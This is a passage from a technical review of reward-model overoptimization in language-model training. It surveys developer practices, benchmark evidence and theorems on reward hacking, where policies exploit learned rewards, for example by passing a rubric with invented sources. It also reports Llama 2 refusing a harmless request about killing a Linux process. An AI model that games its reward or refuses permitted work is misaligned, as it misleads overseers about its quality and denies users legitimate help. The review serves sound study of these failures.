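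The team took several precautions with the helpfulness reward model. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. The team averaged the judgments, dropped pairs without a clear winner, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, which left 66,000 pairs. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, apart from its scoring layer, so it was probably far larger than the proxies in most published experiments. The failure on Codeforces occurred despite the reward model's size and the balanced lengths.

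The final stage raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1% to 87.6%, the score on Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%, and the model's Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. These gains can't be attributed to the learned rewards, because the same stage included 1,700 steps of training on reasoning tasks. Another problem with the Arena-Hard result is that DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs with a prompt in the Arena-Hard format. The policy therefore learned to satisfy a judge much like the one that later graded it, although the benchmark used a GPT-4 model as its judge.

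The KL penalty probably did little to limit how far R1 moved. Its weight was only 0.001, and in the first stage the team replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues say that the final stage kept most of the earlier settings. If it kept the replacement schedule, the reference policy changed once during the phase with learned rewards. Keeping that phase short was therefore probably a more important safeguard than the penalty.

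For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples for supervised training and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues call longer training on such tasks an open challenge.

### Retraining and averaging at Meta and Google

Meta, by contrast, retrained repeatedly. For Llama 2, in 2023, it collected human comparisons of its latest chat models' responses in weekly batches and used them to update its reward models. For Llama 3, in 2024, it went through six rounds of collecting preferences and training. Each round used DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues and the developers of χPO disagree about the theory behind this remedy. Meta also averaged the weights of models, including reward models, that were trained on different versions of the data or with different settings.

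Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 describes training with weight-averaged reward models and with a version of WARP, which averages policies. The Llama and Gemma reports don't compare the finished models with versions trained without these methods. The controlled evidence for averaging comes from the WARM and WARP papers, which used smaller models. Meta's tests of constrained training on Llama 3 70B were closer to a controlled comparison at large scale, but the constrained method also used information that ordinary PPO did not.

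Regular updates didn't prevent Llama 2's best-known fault, refusing harmless requests. In Lambert's example, a user asked how to kill (stop) a Linux process, and the model refused on the ground that harming a process would be unethical. Lambert thinks such refusals mostly reflect an overly cautious period of development, not a limit of RLHF. If he is right, fresh labels collected under the same guidelines would have reinforced the behavior.

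### Models that judge against written criteria

Several recent reports describe replacing or supplementing the usual reward model with a language model that evaluates responses. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model interacts with real and simulated environments. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, Moonshot combined checkable rewards for mathematics, code and logic with a self-critique rubric reward, for which the model helps judge its own responses against a written list of criteria.

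*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a mixture of three kinds of reward for general training:

- **Fixed rules** are precise and easy to interpret, but they cover only what a program can check.
- **Outcome reward models** give low-variance scores and make training efficient, but policies can exploit them more easily.
- **Generative reward models** use a language model to produce an evaluation. Z.ai considers them harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

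Higher variance may be the smaller problem, because random errors largely cancel over many prompts, while a consistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction. But a generative judge can also have consistent biases, and the report doesn't give measurements comparing how easily policies exploit each kind of reward.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself serves as a generative reward model that judges responses with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says this produces robust scores with only a small set of human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning to evaluate difficult responses. DeepSeek reports using this method at very large scale, since the larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters,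 but it doesn't report a comparison with a separate reward model.

Using one network as both policy and judge could help because the judge improves as the policy learns to reason better, which gives it a better chance of spotting a clever but wrong answer. But it also makes shared errors more likely, since a network that has learned a false claim may both write it and approve it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that rewards from an AI judge inherit that judge's blind spots, even when the judge is a separate model. Human annotations can correct only those errors they cover.

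Rubrics also limit the reward, since a response can't do better than meet all the criteria. But a policy can meet all the criteria without giving a good answer. For example, if a rubric requires a cited source, a response with an invented source may pass unless the judge checks that the source exists.

### KL penalties and distillation in 2026

Z.ai removed the KL penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up improvement. It still clipped each update, as in PPO, and discarded tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the program that generated the responses and the program that updated the policy. Neither measure limits how far the policy can move over a whole run. The rewards at this stage only marked answers right or wrong, but judge models assigned some of them, so the policy may still have had a learned reward to exploit. *GLM-5* doesn't specify whether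 the later general stage, which relied more on learned rewards, had a KL penalty.

Both Z.ai and DeepSeek now finish training with on-policy distillation. The policy writes a response, and training compares its probabilities with those of a teacher model. Z.ai uses

log[π_teacher(token) / π(token)]

as the advantage of each generated token. On average over the policy's own responses, this equals −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), so distillation works like a KL penalty without any other reward. The teachers for GLM-5 are the final checkpoints of its earlier training stages, and the aim is to recover skills that later stages had weakened. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, for fields such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them into one model. This replaced the stage of mixed reinforcement learning that its previous model had used.

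The two developers calculate the divergence differently. Suppose the policy gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Z.ai's method uses only the token that the policy generated, so its estimate is either −0.59 or 1.61. DeepSeek's method averages over the entire vocabulary, which gives 0.51 every time. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, estimates from single tokens vary so much that they often make training unstable. Neither report compares the two methods.

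Distillation may repair some of the damage from optimizing a learned reward. For example, if general training weakened a policy's coding, a teacher from the earlier reasoning stage could restore it. But on open-ended prompts, the teacher may also have been trained against a learned reward, and the policy would then copy any exploits the teacher had acquired. Neither developer presents distillation as a remedy for overoptimization.

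### Choosing which checkpoint to release

Developers that publish their training recipes provide somewhat more evidence about the side effects of preference training. Lambert worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit research institute that developed them. He reports that the DPO stage in Tülu 3 made the model chattier and also better at mathematics, coding and instruction following than the supervised checkpoint before it. This comparison shows that preference training doesn't have to sacrifice other skills, but not which part of the recipe protected them or what more optimization would have done.

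Lambert also reports that preference training in repeated loops or with abundant data can improve chat performance while worsening mathematics and coding, and that it reliably raises scores from AI judges without proportional gains in Chatbot Arena or real use. The Olmo 3 team released a checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of one that maximized AI-judged chat scores. This choice follows the same principle as using an independent monitor, because tests with known answers are less likely to reward the same qualities as a chat judge, though they can't detect flattery or poor writing.

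Developers can also optimize a model for human votes. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental chat version took second place on Chatbot Arena. According to Lambert, Meta had tuned that version for the site's voters, and it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model behaved very differently and placed far down the leaderboard when the site later ranked it. This case shows that voters' approval can be a poor measure of a model, but Lambert doesn't describe how Meta tuned the experimental version, so it doesn't show which training method caused the gap.

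### Methods that the reports don't mention

The table lists the main practices and the evidence for each one.

| Developer and model | Year | Practice or event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 and 3 | 2023–2024 | repeated collection of preferences and retraining | stated practice |
| Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 | 2024 | DPO after supervised training | comparison of successive stages |
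| Google, Gemma 3 | 2025 | averaged reward models and policies | stated practice |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2025 | learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps | stated practice, with one run showing the failure |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 2025 | user ratings added to the reward | incident report |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 2025 | checkable rewards and self-critique against rubrics | stated practice |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 2025 | checkpoint chosen for skills over judged chat scores | stated practice |
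| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 2026 | mixed rewards, no KL penalty in reasoning training | stated practice |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 2026 | policy as its own judge, distillation from specialists | stated practice |

None of these entries is a controlled test of a method for mitigating overoptimization. In their descriptions of rewards and reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1*, *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* don't mention chi-squared penalties, conservative reward model ensembles, uncertainty penalties based on a reward model's features, or multipliers that hold rewards at proxy points. GLM-5's mixture of rewards resembles an ensemble, but Z.ai describes it as combining different strengths and doesn't mention lowering the reward when the components disagree.

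This silence is weak evidence that developers don't use such methods, and weaker evidence that the methods fail at scale. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention a KL penalty or a stopping rule, but few readers would conclude that OpenAI trains without any limit on optimization. DeepSeek says only that the reinforcement learning settings for V4's specialists are close to those in its earlier work. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details, and they rarely publish the methods they abandoned. Lambert, who has worked on such models, calls the KL penalty the main way to control overoptimization in practice. GLM-5's reasoning stage is an exception, and in R1 the penalty was so weak that the developers relied mainly on other safeguards.

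## Better reward models or more cautious optimizers

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on a better reward model or on keeping the policy away from responses that the reward model misjudges. The case for better reward models runs as follows:

1. With a given reward model, a stronger penalty or an earlier stop only picks a point on a fixed curve of gold reward against KL divergence.
2. A better reward model raises the whole curve.
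3. Developers can tell which reward model is better before they train a policy against it.

The case for caution starts from the reward model's flaws:

1. Every learned reward disagrees with the true reward somewhere.
2. A strong enough optimizer will find the disagreements.
3. Limiting how far the policy can search avoids most of the damage and keeps most of the gain.

Dai and colleagues' penalty on unsupported tokens reached a higher gold reward than a KL penalty did with the same reward model, so caution can raise the curve if it targets responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. The claim that caution only picks a point on the curve rests mainly on one comparison by Gao and colleagues, who varied the weight of an ordinary KL penalty. The claim that improving the reward model raises the curve has better support, since larger reward models and more data both raised it in Gao and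 colleagues' experiments, though a developer still has to know which of two reward models is better.

### Whether benchmarks identify the better reward model

Most reward model benchmarks measure accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies against several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the policies. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

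Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human choices between chatbot answers with 2,555 prompts that have 32 answers each, which programs can check for correctness. The 32 answers can be used to plot a best-of-n curve for each reward model. On one set of coding problems, many reward models showed overoptimization within 32 samples, or 2.5 nats. Frick and colleagues say PPO moves a policy about this far, but it often goes much further, to about 16 nats in Chang and colleagues' summarization runs.

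Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that the usefulness of a reward model benchmark depends on the optimizer. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, and usually asks the reward model to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on seven other tests. That correlation is strong, but best-of-16 is mild optimization, reaching a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original policy.

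With PPO, the benchmark score was a much weaker predictor of policy quality. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy against 17 reward models. Very low scores did predict worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model.

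These results use only the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so they don't measure resistance to overoptimization. A reward model whose policy peaks and then collapses would look as good as one whose policy reaches the same peak and stays there.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark designs by how well they predict overoptimization. It recommends using correct and incorrect responses that are otherwise similar, making many comparisons per prompt, and including responses from a variety of models. However, scores that correlated extremely well with the degree of overoptimization were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. Resistance to exploitation isn't enough by itself, since a reward model that gives every response the same score can't be exploited but also gives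 the policy nothing to learn from.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Reinforcement learning depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. If the likely responses have almost the same score, the objective is nearly flat and the policy hardly changes.

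Suppose a policy can give three responses, and two reward models score them:

| Response | Probability | True value | Flat model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 49.99% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0.01% | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly. The steep model ranks C above B, so its accuracy is 67%. But the reward variance is about 0.0002 under the flat model and 1.0 under the steep one. If each response has its own parameter, policy gradient training changes that parameter at the rate

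π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

For A, the rate starts at 0.005 under the flat model and 0.5 under the steep one. By the time the probability of A reaches 90% under the steep model, it has reached only 51% under the flat one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training longer hardly helps, because the optimal policy under the flat model chooses A only 55% of the time.

The steep model's mistake does almost no harm here because the policy hardly ever produces C. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it counts every error as harmful, even though errors vary in how they affect training.

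Multiplying all scores by 50 would fix this example. GRPO's normalization has a similar effect, but it also magnifies small errors.

Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so the flat model works perfectly for it. Razin and colleagues prove that any perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, which may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

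They also prove that, as reward variance falls, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. This result holds for ordinary language models trained with exact gradients, but their proof that an inaccurate reward model can beat a perfect one requires a separate parameter for each response, as in the example.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on each of seven rewards: five proxies, the gold reward, and a flattened version of the gold reward with the same ranking. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy (including accuracy on other models' responses) had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only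 seven rewards, and the researchers built the flattened one to show this effect.

Early in training, one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. With longer training, gold reward under the proxies leveled off sooner and could fall. Training on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Accuracy therefore matters more as training continues, while variance matters most at the start.

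The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and no reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the highest reward variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

### Larger reward models and language model judges

Larger reward models usually score higher than smaller ones of the same family. On Frick and colleagues' pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the Athene reward model scored 62% with 8 billion parameters and 69% with 70 billion. But the Nemotron-4 reward model, with 340 billion parameters, scored only 61%, while one 8-billion-parameter model scored 64%. On coding problems, Nemotron-4 did no better than chance. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks also worked against it, so size alone doesn't make a reward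 model hard to exploit.

The accuracy of a language model acting as a judge can depend on the prompt. In the same test, Claude 3.5 scored 68% with one judging prompt and 59% with another. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from Skywork. The Skywork model had the higher overall score across the six categories, at 84.1% compared with 79.5%.

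These scores come from fixed responses, so they don't measure how reliable a judge remains when a policy trains against it. DeepSeek and Z.ai have described training with generative judges, but neither account includes a controlled comparison. The case for generative judges under optimization is therefore much weaker than their benchmark scores suggest.

### Whether every learned reward fails somewhere

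*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first reward and lower the second. It proves that if every policy is allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. A learned reward will almost never rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so this result comes close to proving the premise that every learned reward fails somewhere.

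However, the theorem doesn't imply that optimization does harm. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both rewards. Always giving the middle response instead raises the proxy reward to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0.5, so the pair is hackable, even though the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the best response.

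The theorem also applies under a KL budget. If the three responses start out equally likely, moving 0.55 percentage points of probability from the best response and 0.45 from the worst to the middle one raises the proxy reward by 0.0005 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. Any KL budget above zero allows some shift of this kind. The budget can keep the loss of true reward small, but only if the errors don't have heavy tails.

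The result changes when there are only finitely many policies, such as a few saved checkpoints. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem for this case. Under a mild condition, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some different, non-constant reward, but the developer's reward model isn't guaranteed to form such a pair with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, the optimized one and the reference. The proxy and true rewards are then unhackable as long as a gain in proxy reward doesn't come with a loss in true reward, which is much easier to achieve.

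### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no evaluation can fully prevent reward hacking. They adapt an economic model of employees whose employer can measure only part of their work. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If a quality has true weight w and evaluation weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were

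λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

where λ measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into the uncovered qualities, and that total true quality ends up below the best possible.

The loss can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If all true and evaluation weights equal 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality, but total quality is only 5% below the best possible. The theorem also doesn't show that training makes the policy worse, because it compares the agent with an ideal one rather than with the starting policy. The agent in this model already follows the true weights when λ = 0, so the evaluation can't improve it.

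Wang and Huang's proof requires that some qualities have no effect on the evaluation, although they claim to assume only that the evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities. The weaker assumption isn't enough, because a single score equal to total true quality would cause no distortion. The stronger one is realistic for many reward models, but a better reward model could leave out fewer qualities.

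They also argue that tools make the problem worse. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050, so an evaluation that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share. They further claim that hacking becomes more severe without limit, but this doesn't follow from the model. Under the example's assumptions, the loss falls from 5% when half of the qualities are covered to 3.5% when a tenth are and 0.5% when 1% are, because when few are covered, the uncovered qualities compete mostly with one another for effort. They separately conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

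### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V. The threshold lies between the result of optimizing an unrelated reward, which they expect to be very bad, and the result of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

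(1/p) · KL(V ‖ v)

of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The value v is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v.

If V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a designer using only preference labels would need at least 2.3 billion of them. The factor 1/p is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and the proxy has to identify good ones among whichever outcomes turn out to be possible.

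The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Real reward models rely on such similarities. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same reward, and p becomes the chance that a group can be reached. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument depends on this assumption. If the outcomes in a group of 1,000 were instead each independently possible with probability 1/1,000, at least one would be possible 63% of the time, and the multiplier 1/p would fall from 1,000 to 1.6.

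Their third theorem supports cautious optimization. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are actually better than others. But the theorem doesn't say how large the gain is or how to find the right amount of optimization. They also suggest updating the reward during training, which would drop the assumption of a fixed proxy.

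### Experiments that change both

Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, the size of the proxy and the amount of optimization. Their theoretical limit on the gain in gold reward shows how the options interact. The table gives this limit in standard deviations of gold reward, assuming that each response is a candidate answer to 1% of prompts.

| KL budget | 10,000 comparisons | 1 million comparisons |
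|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 nats | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Using 100 times as much data raises the limit considerably at 9 nats but not at all at 4 nats, where the policy can't move far enough to use the extra data. A better reward model therefore helps more when the developer also allows more optimization. However, the experiments did not involve training a policy.

Two experiments described earlier also varied both the reward model and the optimizer's caution, and in each, caution helped less when the reward model was better. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic selection helped with the weak reward model but not with the stronger one, and Eisenstein and colleagues' policies needed the stronger KL penalty with the smallest reward model but not with the largest. None of the three experiments compares the two options at equal cost, for example by spending the same budget either on new preference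 labels or on human evaluations to find the best stopping point.
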